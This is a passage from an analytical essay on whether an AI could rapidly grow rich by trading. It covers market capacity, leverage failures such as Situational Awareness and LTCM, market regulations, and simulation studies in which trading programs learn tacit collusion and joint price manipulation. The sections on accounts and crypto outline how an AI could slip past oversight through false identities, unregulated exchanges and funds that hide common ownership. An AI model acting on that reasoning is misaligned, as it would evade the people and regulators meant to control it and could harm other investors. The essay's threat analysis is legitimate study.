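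Renaissance also ran larger funds for the public. In 2020 Medallion gained 76% while the public funds had double-digit losses, but the gap isn't always so wide. Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) reports that in 2016 Medallion gained 25% after its higher fees, while two of the other funds gained 21.5% and 10.7%. The public funds may have used different methods, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. It does show that even a firm as successful as Renaissance could not simply earn Medallion's returns on more money.

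Medallion's $10 billion isn't a limit for every trader, however. Hudson River Trading made 21% in a single quarter on about twice as much. Markets have grown, and Hudson River may have found strategies that work with more money. An AI could presumably raise the limit further.

### Could an AI keep finding new mistakes?

The optimist in the LessWrong exchange answered the problem of limited capacity by saying that an AI can always look for another mispriced company. Ten opportunities do bring in ten times as much as one if they are independent. The formula for the best trade can be used to estimate how far an AI could increase its profits this way.

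Suppose an AI could correctly predict an average move of 0.5%, up or down, in every share in the world on every trading day. This would be extraordinary. With a daily volatility of 2%, its predictions would have a correlation of about 0.25 with what actually happened, compared with 0.021 for GPT-5.6 Luna's scores of news headlines. The AI would make about $46,300 for each $1 billion of trading. At the 2018 level of about $114 trillion, that comes to $5.3 billion a year. The table also shows how long the AI could make 2% a day, starting with $1 million, before it reached this maximum:

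| Average move predicted | Orders as a share of all trading | Maximum profit per year | Trading days of growth at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.7% | $0.7 billion | 246 |
| 0.5% | 2.8% | $5.3 billion | 351 |
| 1% | 11% | $42 billion | 456 |
| 2% | 44% | $338 billion | 561 |

Each doubling of the predicted move multiplies the maximum profit by eight but extends the rapid growth by only 105 trading days, or five months. Once the AI reaches that maximum, its wealth rises by roughly the same amount each year. At $42 billion a year, it would need about 24 years to accumulate $1 trillion.

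These figures are rough, and the last two rows are especially doubtful. Researchers have mostly tested the square-root law on orders below 10% of daily volume. If a single trader that was nearly always right accounted for 44% of trading, many others would stop trading and volume would shrink. It is also generous to assume that the AI makes 2% a day all the way to the maximum, and earning that much in the first rows would require borrowed money.

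On the other hand, the table includes only shares. The main S&P 500 future alone traded about $200 billion a day in 2010–12. With a daily volatility of 1% and the same correlation of 0.25, an AI could make about $4.6 million a day from it, or $1.2 billion a year. Adding other futures, bonds and currencies could plausibly raise the total several times over. The formula also doesn't cover market making. The three leading trading firms' $64 billion in 2025 shows that a lot of money is outside this calculation.

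The AI could also forecast monthly moves. If it did so with the same correlation of 0.25, and the square-root law held for orders spread over a month, it would make about $24 billion a year from the world's shares, more than four times as much as from daily forecasts. But it would need positions of about $264 billion and would earn only 0.76% a month on them. Rapid enrichment requires a very high return on a very large sum, and a trader can earn very high returns only on small sums.

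A thousand predictions usually don't provide a thousand independent opportunities. *Factor Models for Alpha Streams* (2014) shows that the capacity of a collection of strategies depends on how closely their results are correlated. The collection's risk also depends on this correlation. If 1,000 equally large bets have an average correlation of 0.05 with one another, they are about as risky as 20 independent bets, and adding another million hardly reduces the risk further. An AI could lower the correlation by trading in more varied markets, such as weather-dependent crops and small companies' bonds, but many of those markets are small, so it would quickly reach the limit of what it could profitably trade in them.

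An AI could earn far more by looking everywhere for pricing mistakes than by trading on one good idea. It might also make a large initial gain from mistakes that have accumulated because nobody else could see them. Once it had corrected those, its income would depend on how quickly new ones appeared, which depends on news and other people's trading rather than on how much money the AI has.

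## Could borrowing speed this up, and what can stop a fast-growing trader?

A hedge fund called Situational Awareness reported a return of 439% after fees for the first half of 2026, or about 1.4% per trading day. That is not far below the 2% a day in the argument for rapid enrichment, and the fund earned it on billions of dollars. Its human managers borrowed heavily to bet on AI companies. In July the fund lost two thirds of its value.

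### What borrowing does to gains and losses

Suppose a trader has $100 of its own, borrows another $300 and buys $400 of shares. Its positions are four times its own money, so its leverage is four. Ignoring interest, these are the results:

| Change in share prices | Value of shares | Left after repaying $300 | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| +25% | $500 | $200 | +100% |
| +10% | $440 | $140 | +40% |
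| −10% | $360 | $60 | −40% |
| −25% | $300 | $0 | −100% |

The lender will issue a margin call, a demand for more cash or collateral, before prices fall 25%. Hedge funds mostly borrow from prime brokers, the divisions of banks that lend to funds and hold their shares as collateral. According to Valyu's *Situationally Unaware* (2026), prime brokers typically require the fund's own money to stay above 20 to 30% of the value of its positions. With a 20% requirement, the trader in the example gets a margin call once prices fall more than 6.25%. With a 30% requirement, it could not have reached a leverage of four.

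If the trader has no spare cash, it has to sell. After a 10% fall it has $60 of its own, which supports only $300 of shares, so it must sell $60 worth. If that sale pushes the price down another 2%, the remaining shares are worth $294 and the trader's own money falls to $54. That supports $270 of shares, so it must sell another $24. *Awareness of a Leveraged Situation* (Sosnick, 2026) describes this feedback loop as a danger for funds with large, concentrated positions, because each sale weakens the collateral behind the remaining loans.

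Borrowing can make a trader grow faster. A strategy that gains 0.5% a day takes about five and a half years to multiply money by 1,000. With fourfold leverage and no interest, it gains 2% a day and takes less than a year and a half. But an order's price impact depends on its size, whether or not the money is borrowed, so a trader that borrows reaches its strategy's capacity sooner and earns no more once it gets there.

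Risk sets a limit too, and often a lower one. Brown (2026), in *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning*, imagines a portfolio of AI shares that beats cash by 40% a year with a volatility of 50%, which would be a very large advantage. The Kelly formula puts the best leverage for it at 1.6. Extending Brown's example to other amounts of leverage gives:

| Leverage | Long-run growth per year, above cash | Chance of gaining 439% or more in six months | Chance of losing two thirds or more in six months |
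|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no borrowing) | +32% | Less than 1 in 100,000 | 0.02% |
| 1.6 | +38% | 0.35% | 1.3% |
| 4 | −33% | 9% | 26% |

Borrowing the best possible amount adds only six percentage points a year. At a leverage of four, huge six-month gains become fairly common, but even a trader with an edge loses money in the long run. A trader with no edge would still have about a 3% chance of gaining 439% in six months at that leverage. A return of this size is therefore much better evidence of a very large bet than of great skill.

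### The rise of Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, started the fund in 2024 after publishing an essay of the same name about the approach of superhuman AI. The fund bought shares in companies that supply memory chips, electricity and data centres for AI, and shorted software companies, expecting AI to take their business. The Next Web's *Situational Awareness ran two auctions at once*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that the fund grew from about $1.5 billion in the summer of 2025 to more than $45 billion in early July 2026.

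Much of the fund's thirtyfold growth in a year was other people's money, so it is weaker evidence than it looks for the exponential growth that believers in rapid enrichment imagine. Sosnick says that new investments contributed as much as $20 billion while the fund grew from $3 billion to $45 billion. Valyu puts the original investment at about $225 million, and Hedgeweek's *When leverage becomes systemic* puts the fund's total gain since it began at more than 1,000%. A 1,000% gain would have turned $225 million into about $2.5 billion, which is all that an AI with the same returns would have had if it could not attract outside investors.

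The fund's bets against software companies gave it less protection than they seemed to, because they relied on the same opinion about AI as its investments in chip makers. Suppose a fund owns $100 of chip makers and has sold short $100 of software companies. If the whole market falls by 20%, it loses $20 on the chip makers and gains $20 on the short sales. But if investors lose faith in AI, chip makers might fall by 20% while software companies rise by 10%, and the fund loses $30.

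### Six days in July

In mid-July, cheaper AI models from China unsettled investors in AI companies. Over the month, SanDisk fell by 47%, Bloom Energy by 31% and Micron by 29%. All three were among the fund's largest holdings. Baijal points out in *The Situational Awareness Collapse* that the S&P 500 still stayed near record highs throughout.

On 24 July, Aschenbrenner wrote to investors that this seemed a good time to add money. Over the next four days, several stocks the fund held fell by another 9 to 24%, and the shares of companies it had bet against rose. Its banks demanded more collateral, and the fund sold shares to provide it, which pushed prices down further.

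Other traders had worked out what was happening before the fund announced anything. Prime brokers regularly send their clients summaries of what their hedge fund customers are doing as a group. In July these showed borrowing against technology shares falling, so a large investor was evidently in trouble. Rivals could also look up what the fund had owned, since US managers of large share portfolios must publish their holdings within 45 days of the end of each quarter, as kiankyars (2026) explains in a blog post about the fund. The list available in July was from 31 March, but it was apparently still good enough for rivals to work out what was happening. By Valyu's account it included about $250 million of SanDisk shares, while the fund held $5.7 billion of them by the end of June.

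According to *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026), rivals shorted shares the fund held because they expected it to have to sell. Aschenbrenner compared the result to a bank run. But Valyu cites the analytics firm S3 Partners, which concluded that short sellers had not deliberately targeted the fund and blamed its concentrated positions in crowded trades. Under either explanation, a fund with less debt could have waited to sell.

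On 29 July the fund tried to sell part of its stake in the AI company Anthropic at a 20% discount, with a 12-hour deadline. Anthropic was still private and had to approve any transfer, so the fund could approach only firms that already owned Anthropic shares. Overnight it instead sold most of its publicly traded shares to Ken Griffin's hedge fund Citadel at about 10% below their market price. Selling them gradually would probably have cost the fund more.

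Citadel gained a lot from the purchase. Its main fund had been roughly flat for July and finished the month up 5.9%, according to The Daily Upside's *Citadel’s Flagship Fund Delivers Standout Gains After Buying Situational’s Distressed Book*. Over the following weeks, Citadel made almost 100 large private sales worth more than $4 billion, Hedgeweek reported.

Situational Awareness survived. A 439% gain followed by a 67% loss still leaves $1.78 for every dollar invested in January, and the fund was up 88.5% for the year by the end of September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. But most of its investors' money arrived after January. If the fund started with $3 billion, took in another $20 billion and ended July with $15 billion, its investors as a group lost $8 billion.

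The fund survived partly because some of its money was hard to take away. Brown notes that prime brokers don't lend against private shares like the Anthropic stake, so they could not seize it. 张 reported in *AI股神”致信投资者* that many early investors also could not withdraw before September. Aschenbrenner has promised investors that he won't borrow from banks again to enlarge the fund's bets.

### How much had the fund really borrowed?

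Some reports contradict themselves. Roytburg gives the leverage as "three to four times" but also says the fund borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own, which is a leverage of four to five. The Next Web's figure of roughly $3 borrowed per dollar implies a leverage of about four, which agrees with the "400%" in several other accounts, so four is the most common estimate.

A leverage of four can't be right for the fund as a whole. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness built major Micron and Sandisk positions before July tech rout* reports that about $11 billion in those two companies made up roughly a quarter of the fund's net assets on 30 June. The fund therefore had about $44 billion of its own money, close to the reported peak. At a leverage of four, it would have borrowed about $135 billion and held about $180 billion of investments. A 17% fall in those investments would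 have caused the whole 67% loss, and the falls of 29 to 47% in its largest holdings would have wiped it out.

The whole fund's leverage was more plausibly about two. If its investments fell by a third on average, it would have needed to hold about $90 billion of them to lose $30 billion. This is a rough guess, because the fund was selling all month and also lost money on its bets against software. The leverage of four probably applied only to the public shares that the banks had financed. Citadel took over these shares, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel acquires majority of Situational Awareness equity book after big losses*.

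The reported portfolio sizes also measure different things. Herbst-Bayliss, Saini and Sen of Reuters put the public shares at $16 billion, which excludes private investments and presumably reflects weeks of selling and falling prices. Early reports said the fund had $10 billion left, and The Next Web later said $15 billion. A 67% loss on $45 billion leaves about $15 billion, so the later figure fits better.

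### Jane Street's worst month

Jane Street, which had invested in the fund Situational Awareness, lost about $15 billion in July, its first monthly loss in about a decade. Doherty and colleagues attribute part of this to the fund and to losing bets on Asian shares, but they don't say how much came from each. Jane Street said its stake in the fund was flat for the year after the fall, so what it lost there was mostly profit from earlier in 2026.

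The firm closed a large part of its positions in the areas where it had lost money and took less risk in other strategies, much as its lenders might have demanded. Even a trader facing no margin call may shrink after a bad month, and while it does, it can't keep compounding at the old rate.

At the same time, Jane Street was preparing to borrow $14.6 billion by selling bonds. Large investors such as Pimco and Fidelity bought them in August, despite the loss. Bonds are a safer way for a trader to borrow, since a fall in a share price normally doesn't force the company to repay them early. But investors lend on these terms to a firm with a long record of profits. A new AI trader would first have to earn that record or find someone to guarantee its debts.

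### Three older failures

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund with two Nobel laureates among its partners, made many trades that seemed unrelated. When Russia defaulted in August 1998, those trades lost money together. Valyu puts the loss at $1.85 billion in one month, 44% of the fund's remaining capital. Fourteen financial institutions then put in $3.625 billion to prevent a collapse. In *A Story as Old as Time*, the economist Craig Pirrong (cpirrong, 2026) adds that LTCM was so large that its own sales moved prices against it and made its trades even more correlated. Even a very intelligent AI could underestimate how likely its bets are to lose money together if it measured their correlation in calm markets, because past prices don't show the effect of its own forced selling.

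Archegos, Bill Hwang's investment firm, failed in 2021 after borrowing from several banks to make a few very large bets. Its lenders would have done best as a group by selling its shares slowly, but each could do better by selling first. Pirrong writes that they had agreed on an orderly sale, but Morgan Stanley sold $5 billion of shares and the others rushed to follow. The slowest lenders took the biggest losses, and Semafor reports that some banks tightened their limits on such lending afterwards. A trader with several lenders can therefore lose everything even if each lender believes the shares are worth more than the current price.

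A software error, rather than debt or a wrong forecast, ruined Knight Capital, then one of the largest market makers in US shares. In late July 2012 its staff began installing new software but missed one of eight servers, which still contained an old, unused program. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that when the software went live on 1 August, Knight's system sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million and needed a rescue within days. An AI that rewrites its own trading programs would have many more chances to make an error like this, though it might also be better at catching one.

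### Accounts, limits and halts

In ordinary markets, several people have the chance to stop an AI from getting rich quickly, although the fourth premise of the argument for rapid enrichment was that nobody does. A program cannot own a brokerage account, because the law treats it as property. Brokers open accounts for people and companies, and must check who is behind them. An AI therefore needs an owner, a willing accomplice or a false identity, and whoever's name is on the account has a legal claim to the money.

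US brokers must also have automatic checks that stop an order before it reaches the exchange if it would exceed the customer's credit limit or looks like a mistake. The SEC's case against Knight was its first under this rule. Ordinary American investors can generally borrow no more than half the price of the shares they buy, which limits their leverage to two. Large funds negotiate with their lenders instead. Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citigroup lent to Situational Awareness, while Jefferies and Barclays refused. Brown and Pirrong ask why the lenders allowed so much borrowing against so few shares.

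Other rules apply to large positions. US regulators limit how many contracts one trader may hold in many commodity futures, and they count accounts under common control as one. Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed US company has to disclose it within days. Exchanges also halt trading when prices move too far. If the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day, all US share trading stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%.

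Regulators redesigned these halts after the flash crash of May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by more than 1,000 points and recovered within the hour. The authorities struggled to explain the crash, and later had the industry build a database that tracks orders across US markets. The database is now running, but WatersTechnology's *The Consolidated Audit Trail faces an uncertain fate* describes pressure from politicians and exchanges to cut it back. Without its records, a regulator would find it much harder to notice that many small accounts were following one AI.

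### India's case against Jane Street

Price impact is normally a cost, but a trader can make money from it by holding a larger bet elsewhere. In July 2025 India's market regulator, SEBI, accused Jane Street of doing this with Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares. According to SEBI's interim order, on the morning of 17 January 2024 Jane Street bought about $525 million of bank shares and futures, which pushed the index up. Meanwhile it used options to place a bet more than seven times as large that the index would fall. Later that day it sold the shares and futures, and the index fell. By SEBI's figures, it lost about $7 million on the shares and futures and gained about $88 million on the options.

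SEBI barred Jane Street from the Indian market and ordered it to hand over about $567 million. Jane Street denied manipulation and described its trades as ordinary arbitrage between the options and the shares. It deposited the money and appealed, and SEBI lifted the ban within about three weeks.

Buying shares while betting on a fall in an index can be a normal way to profit from a price gap, but the same orders can be illegal if their purpose is to move the index. A regulator has to infer that purpose from the pattern of trades. An AI rewarded only for profit might discover this pattern without any concept of manipulation, and its owner would have to explain the trades. SEBI also acted before any court had decided the case, so a trader can lose access to a whole market while it is still contesting the allegations.

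### Weaker gates in crypto

Large crypto exchanges generally check their customers' identities. Decentralised exchanges usually don't, and any person or program with a cryptographic key can trade on them. They have no market-wide halts, and traders don't have to file a list of holdings. On many of them, however, anyone can see an account's positions on the blockchain at any moment, though not the owner's name. By contrast, rivals of Situational Awareness had to rely on a list of its holdings from March.

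Some crypto exchanges offer leverage of 50 times or more. At 50 times, a 2% fall wipes out the trader's money. The exchanges' software closes losing positions automatically, leaving no time for an overnight deal with a firm like Citadel. If the losers can't pay, some exchanges also forcibly close profitable positions on the other side. This happened to some traders in October 2025, when exchanges closed about $19 billion of leveraged crypto positions in roughly a day, according to the data company CoinGlass.

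An AI acting without an owner would find it easiest to start in crypto. Growing very rich there would be harder, because most crypto markets are small and its own orders would soon move prices against it. To spend its profits on most things outside crypto, it would also usually need an exchange or bank that asks for a name.

### What a skilled and patient trader could live with

Most of these rules would hardly slow an AI that traded for an established company, which already has accounts, lawyers and lenders. A 15-minute trading halt would barely delay a plan that takes a year. Disclosure rules mainly expose large positions held for months, so a trader that buys and sells within the day has little to report.

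Lenders would be a problem for an AI that bet everything on a few shares, but much less so for one with thousands of different bets. Hedgeweek's article on leverage quotes an investor who says the largest hedge fund groups hold some positions at up to ten times leverage. Brown thinks Citadel almost certainly had larger total positions than Situational Awareness, but Citadel spreads them widely and quickly cuts back managers who lose money. It learned to do this after its two largest funds lost about half their value in 2008. A skilled AI could presumably learn the same lesson by reading about Citadel, without taking such losses first.

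The ban on manipulation would become harder to comply with as the AI grew, because larger orders move prices more and regulators would examine the reasons for them more closely. Success also attracts regulators' attention. *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* (Parmar, Doherty and White, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the SEC demanded information from major banks about the fund's trading. An inquiry does not mean that anyone broke the law, and the fund said it expected regulators to look closely at funds with significant returns as well as those with dramatic losses.

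An AI could avoid much of this by borrowing little, keeping each position small and dividing its money among several funds with different names. Hiding the funds' common ownership could be illegal, and if they all bought the same shares, they would still push up the price together. Each precaution would also slow the AI's growth, giving rivals more time to catch up. The secretive laboratory in Ethan Mollick's post would have another reason not to borrow, because its prime brokers, which also lend to its competitors, would see every position they financed.

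## What happens when many AI traders compete?

In the argument for rapid enrichment, one AI is far ahead of all the others. Several companies now sell models of similar ability. The three flagship models of autumn 2026 come from different laboratories, and trading firms can rent them. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the supervision of EU markets, asked financial firms about their use of AI. Its report *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) found that 81% of the firms' uses of generative AI rely on commercial models.

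The leading trading firms train their own models and keep them secret, but there are several of them, and they compete with one another. Today's market therefore looks much more like a contest between traders of similar skill than like one AI against everyone else.

### What competition should do to profits

Kyle's insider, who knew that a $50 share was worth $54, did best by buying until the price reached $52. Now suppose that several traders know the true value, and that each buys the amount that suits it best given what the others buy. If the price still rises by one cent per 1,000 shares, the results are:

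| Traders who know the value | Shares each one buys | Final price | Profit of each | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | $52.00 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| 2 | 133,000 | $52.67 | $178,000 | $356,000 |
| 5 | 67,000 | $53.33 | $44,000 | $222,000 |
| 9 | 40,000 | $53.60 | $16,000 | $144,000 |

With nine traders, each earns 4% of what the lone insider earned, and the price ends up much closer to $54. This is the standard reason to expect that equally good AIs would make prices accurate and earn little.

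Two traders could do better if each bought only 100,000 shares. The price would stop at $52, and each would make $200,000 instead of $178,000. But if one buys only 100,000 shares, the other does best by buying 150,000, which earns it $225,000 and leaves the first with $150,000. Regulators have generally assumed that people have to talk to each other to keep such an arrangement going, so they look for evidence that people talked.

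### Two programs that learned to hold back

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether programs could learn to hold back without communicating. Their simulated market extends Kyle's. In every period the programs trade a new asset whose eventual value they know exactly. Noise traders buy and sell at random. Another group of investors ignores the news, buying when the price is below the asset's usual value and selling when it is above. A market maker sets the price, partly to match the asset's true value and partly to avoid holding a large position.

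The programs use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program has a table with a score for every combination of situation and order size. A situation consists of the last price, the last asset's true value and the current asset's true value. With 31 possible prices, ten possible values and 15 order sizes, the table has 46,500 scores. After each trade, the program updates one of them:

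new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best score in the next situation)

The programs choose their orders at random at first, then increasingly choose whichever order has the highest score. They have no information about how the market works or who else is in it. In the main experiments, two programs traded against each other in 1,000 runs, each lasting until neither program had changed its strategy for a million periods.

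When there was little noise trading, each program earned about 54 units per period. By the model's formulas, two traders would earn about 49 each if they competed and about 55 each if they formed a perfect cartel. The programs' profits were therefore roughly three quarters of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. That was only about 10% above the competitive level, because two competing traders already earn nearly as much as they would in a cartel. Almost all of the money came from the investors who ignore the news.

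### How the programs punish each other

During the random phase, large orders earn the most, so both programs begin by placing large orders. These move the price a long way and leave little profit, so their scores slowly fall. Occasionally a program tries a small order at random, and small orders turn out to do better after periods in which the price moved only moderately. Once both programs place small orders after such periods, the price keeps moving moderately and they keep placing small orders. After a strong price movement, however, large orders still have the highest score, so both programs go back to them.

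This works like a threat, although neither program understands what a threat is. Dou and colleagues forced one of the trained programs to place a larger order for one period. That program gained and the other lost. In the next period both placed larger orders, and both earned less than usual. In the example of the $54 share, cheating gains a trader $25,000 once, but each later period of ordinary competition costs it $22,000, so two such periods are enough to make cheating unprofitable. When the researchers removed the last price from the programs' memory, the extra profit disappeared.

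### How a shared mistake has the same effect

If noise traders' orders are large, each program can infer little from the price about what the other did, so punishment cannot work. The programs still earned more than competing traders would, because of an error in how they learn.

Suppose a program places a large order to buy, and noise traders happen to buy heavily at the same time. They push up the price, and the program takes a big loss. Its score for large orders drops sharply, so it stops placing them and never gets the later results that would show the loss was bad luck. If the noise traders happen to sell instead, the program makes a big profit and its score for large orders rises too far. But it keeps placing large orders, and the later results correct the score. Over many periods, the program's score for large orders ends up too low.

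Both programs make this mistake, so both hold back and both gain. When the researchers forced one of them to trade more, it earned more and the other did not react at all. Dou and colleagues call the punishment mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the learning error "artificial stupidity". Which one appears depends on the market:

| | Little noise trading | Heavy noise trading |
|---|---|---|
| Many investors who ignore news | Punishment | Learning error |
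| Few investors who ignore news | Learning error | Learning error |

Under both mechanisms, prices reflected less of what the programs knew, and other people's orders moved the price more. Collusion weakened as the researchers increased the number of programs to nine, although with little noise trading it began to weaken only at four programs.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it normally means a secret agreement, and the Wharton paper rules out any agreement, communication or intent. The objection matters in law, since authorities mostly look for communication or intent, but the investors on the other side of the trades lose the same amount whatever the behavior is called.

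A better trader could also exploit the learning error by placing the large orders that the others wrongly avoid. An earlier version of the paper, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024), argues that rivals would then have to upgrade too, and that after a race to build better algorithms nobody would earn much. When the researchers let the programs choose a setting that controls how well they learn, the programs often settled on a crude one, but a trading firm with a better model is unlikely to hold it back.

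### Programs that plan ahead

The programs in these experiments only react to past results. *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a 2026 paper by Goldstein for the European Central Bank's forum, describes newer experiments by the same team with programs that can also anticipate what will happen next. These programs learned to manipulate the price together, again without communicating.

The programs profit at the expense of momentum traders, who buy because a price has been rising. When an asset's value goes up, the programs buy so much that the price rises well above the new value. Momentum traders then buy too, and the programs sell to them while the price comes back down. If an asset's value rises from $50 to $54, for example, the price might go to $57 before returning to $54. This strategy makes prices overreact to news, whereas ordinary learned collusion makes them underreact.

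### Learners that get in each other's way

*(Deep) Learning to Trade* (Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino, 2025) found nearly the opposite problem: AI traders did worse when there were several of them. The programs use neural networks instead of tables, so they can respond to new situations. Each program divides its money between a safe asset and one of ten large American shares, in a simulation fitted to real market data. The programs receive only information that their own past trades cannot affect, so they cannot learn to punish each other.

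The researchers compared the programs with perfect traders who know exactly how the simulated market works. These are the approximate average returns per period:

| Number of traders | Their combined money, as a share of the company's value | Perfect traders | AI traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.6% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 1% | 4.4% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 10% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 10% | 1.2% | −1.8% |

Even perfect traders earn less as they become larger and more numerous, because of price impact and competition. The AI traders fall further behind perfect traders under these conditions. They cut their positions too little as they grow and expand them too much when they have more rivals.

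The cause that Gufler and colleagues emphasise is that programs try out random positions while they learn, and these move the price. The other programs then can't tell whether a good return came from their own decision or from another program's experiment. When both later faced the same opponents, an AI trained alongside four perfect traders did 2.8% better per period than one trained alongside four experimenting AIs.

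The study's breakdown suggests that the AI traders did badly mainly because they were poor at working out the best response to a fixed set of strategies. With five traders and 10% of the company's value, they fell about three percentage points short, and rivals' experiments accounted for only one of those points.

A trader that is far ahead does better when its rivals make mistakes. A perfect trader facing four of these flawed AIs would have earned about 2.1% per period, compared with 1.2% against four other perfect traders.

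Learning errors can push profits in either direction. Dou and colleagues' programs traded too cautiously and gained as a group, while Gufler and colleagues' programs traded too aggressively and lost. The aggressive programs had the benefit of making returns less predictable from public information. But in the most crowded case, sudden sales moved the price more than they would have with no AI traders.

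### Would this happen in a real market?

Goldstein argues that experiments on AI carry over to the real world better than experiments on people, because being in a laboratory doesn't itself change how a program behaves. That is a fair point, but the real market differs from the simulated one in ways that affect what the programs learn.

One difference is time, since the programs of Dou and colleagues needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on stable strategies. If a period lasted one second, that would be between three and a half years and more than 8,000 years of US stock trading. Firms can train their programs in simulations instead, but two programs trained separately at rival firms would lack the long shared history in which mutual restraint developed. The learning error seems more likely than mutual restraint to persist under separate training, since each program can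 make it on its own.

The simulated market also has a fixed number of traders, all with perfect knowledge of the asset's value. In a real market, newcomers can enter and place the large orders that the existing traders avoid. But people have held back in a similar way in a market with many more participants. Dou and colleagues cite research from 1994 on why dealers in the Nasdaq market avoided prices in odd eighths of a dollar, a habit that kept spreads wide.

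Trading firms do experiment with reinforcement learning. Hudson River Trading's blog describes a project that compared two such methods with a simple rule for buying or selling a given amount before the end of the day. That task is much narrower than deciding what to trade. Researchers can't easily look for learned collusion in market records because, as Goldstein notes, they don't know which traders use which algorithms. The collusion experiments show that it is possible, but nobody yet knows how common it is.

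### The Flash Crash

Trading programs that don't learn can also destabilise a market. On 6 May 2010, an investor wanted to protect a shareholding by selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are S&P 500 futures, worth roughly $4 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, which summarises the official investigation, the investor used an algorithm that sold contracts at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

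High-frequency traders bought many of these contracts at first. Once they held more than they wanted, they began to sell aggressively as well. This increased the trading volume, so the investor's algorithm sold faster, as *Flash Crash report released* (2010) explains. Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m., the price of the future fell about 3%, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

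The high-frequency firms then started buying contracts and quickly reselling them to one another. They traded about 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Because the algorithm's sales were set at 9% of trading volume, those trades alone would have allowed it to sell another 2,430 contracts, even though hardly anyone wanted to keep the contracts.

Arbitrageurs carried the fall into the stock market by buying the cheap futures and selling shares. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that about 8,000 shares and funds lost as much as 15% within minutes before recovering. It also reports that some people in the industry doubted the official explanation. US regulators responded with five-minute trading halts for any share whose price moves 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

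According to the official account, the high-frequency firms did not start the crash. Each had a sensible rule against holding a large position in a falling market. But because their rules were similar, there were far fewer real buyers than one would expect from the trading volume.

### Many agents, one model

AI agents might act even more alike if they run on the same model, as crypto agents did in the DX Terminal Pro tournament when they rushed into the same token. Economists at the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund, worry about ordinary investors who ask a chatbot for a strategy and follow it without much thought. Paperjam's *How GenAI could trigger the next financial crisis* quotes their warning that models with similar training data could produce "correlated strategies" and sudden shortages of buyers or sellers.

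ESMA's figure of 81% makes this risk look larger than it is. It covers all kinds of financial firms and tasks, including work at credit rating agencies unrelated to placing orders. In almost half of the uses, the model also looks things up in a chosen set of documents, and in 15% the firm has trained the model further. Firms also have a strong reason to make their agents different, since four AIs that all buy the same underpriced share can easily turn a profit into a loss. An ordinary investor with a chatbot has the same reason but is less likely to know what other people's chatbots recommended.

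### What supervisors said in 2026

On 26 February 2026, ESMA issued guidance for national supervisors on algorithmic trading, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026). It covers checks on orders, testing, outsourcing and the use of AI. Trading counts as algorithmic even when a person intervenes, as long as a program sets any detail of the order other than where to send it, according to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*. An LLM agent that chooses how many shares to buy would therefore presumably count, even if its owner approves every trade.

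The guidance is not binding, and CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* notes that the EU's main law on financial markets doesn't explicitly address AI in trading. According to Linklaters' *MiFID II*, one test is whether a firm's systems can handle twice their highest trading volume of the past six months. This test helps guard against breakdowns, but a firm could easily pass it and still take part in learned collusion or a crash, because both depend on what other firms' programs do.

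The Dutch markets regulator, AFM, paid more attention to such interactions in *AI in Capital Markets* (2026). It expects how markets work to depend increasingly on how AI models are designed and interact. RegAlert's *Human Involvement and Clear Responsibility Crucial for AI Deployment in Capital Markets* (2026) lists algorithmic collusion without coordination among AFM's concerns.

It is hard to know which rule would help. Gufler and colleagues propose testing each program alone in a simulated market that responds to its orders, then alongside other programs. Dou and colleagues warn that limiting programs' memory might prevent punishment but worsen the learning error.

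### Can one AI stay ahead?

Competition between AIs of similar skill makes lasting dominance by one of them less likely. Learned collusion does little to change this. It could let a group of AI traders keep more of the profit, but they would share that profit, and collusion gets harder as the group grows.

An AI with a large lead, by contrast, earns more when its rivals make mistakes. It would also earn much more if it drove them out. In the example with nine informed traders, each makes $16,000, while a trader that drove out the other eight would make $400,000. But a second trader that learned the share's true value could then come back and earn $178,000, so the rivals would have a strong reason to catch up. The first microwave firms kept their lead for only about two years. To dominate for longer, an AI would have to keep finding things that its rivals don't know, and its owner would have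 to improve it at least as fast as rival owners improve theirs.

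## Would AI trading concentrate wealth?

An AI that stayed ahead of its rivals for years could make its owner extremely rich. Whether this would noticeably change how the world's wealth is divided depends on how large trading profits are compared with everything people own.

### Trading profits next to the world's wealth

UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* estimates that households in 56 markets, which hold more than 92% of the world's wealth, owned about $518 trillion at the end of 2025. This wealth is already very unequally divided. The richest 1.5% of adults own 48.4% of it, and the poorest 42%, who have less than $10,000 each, own 0.6%.

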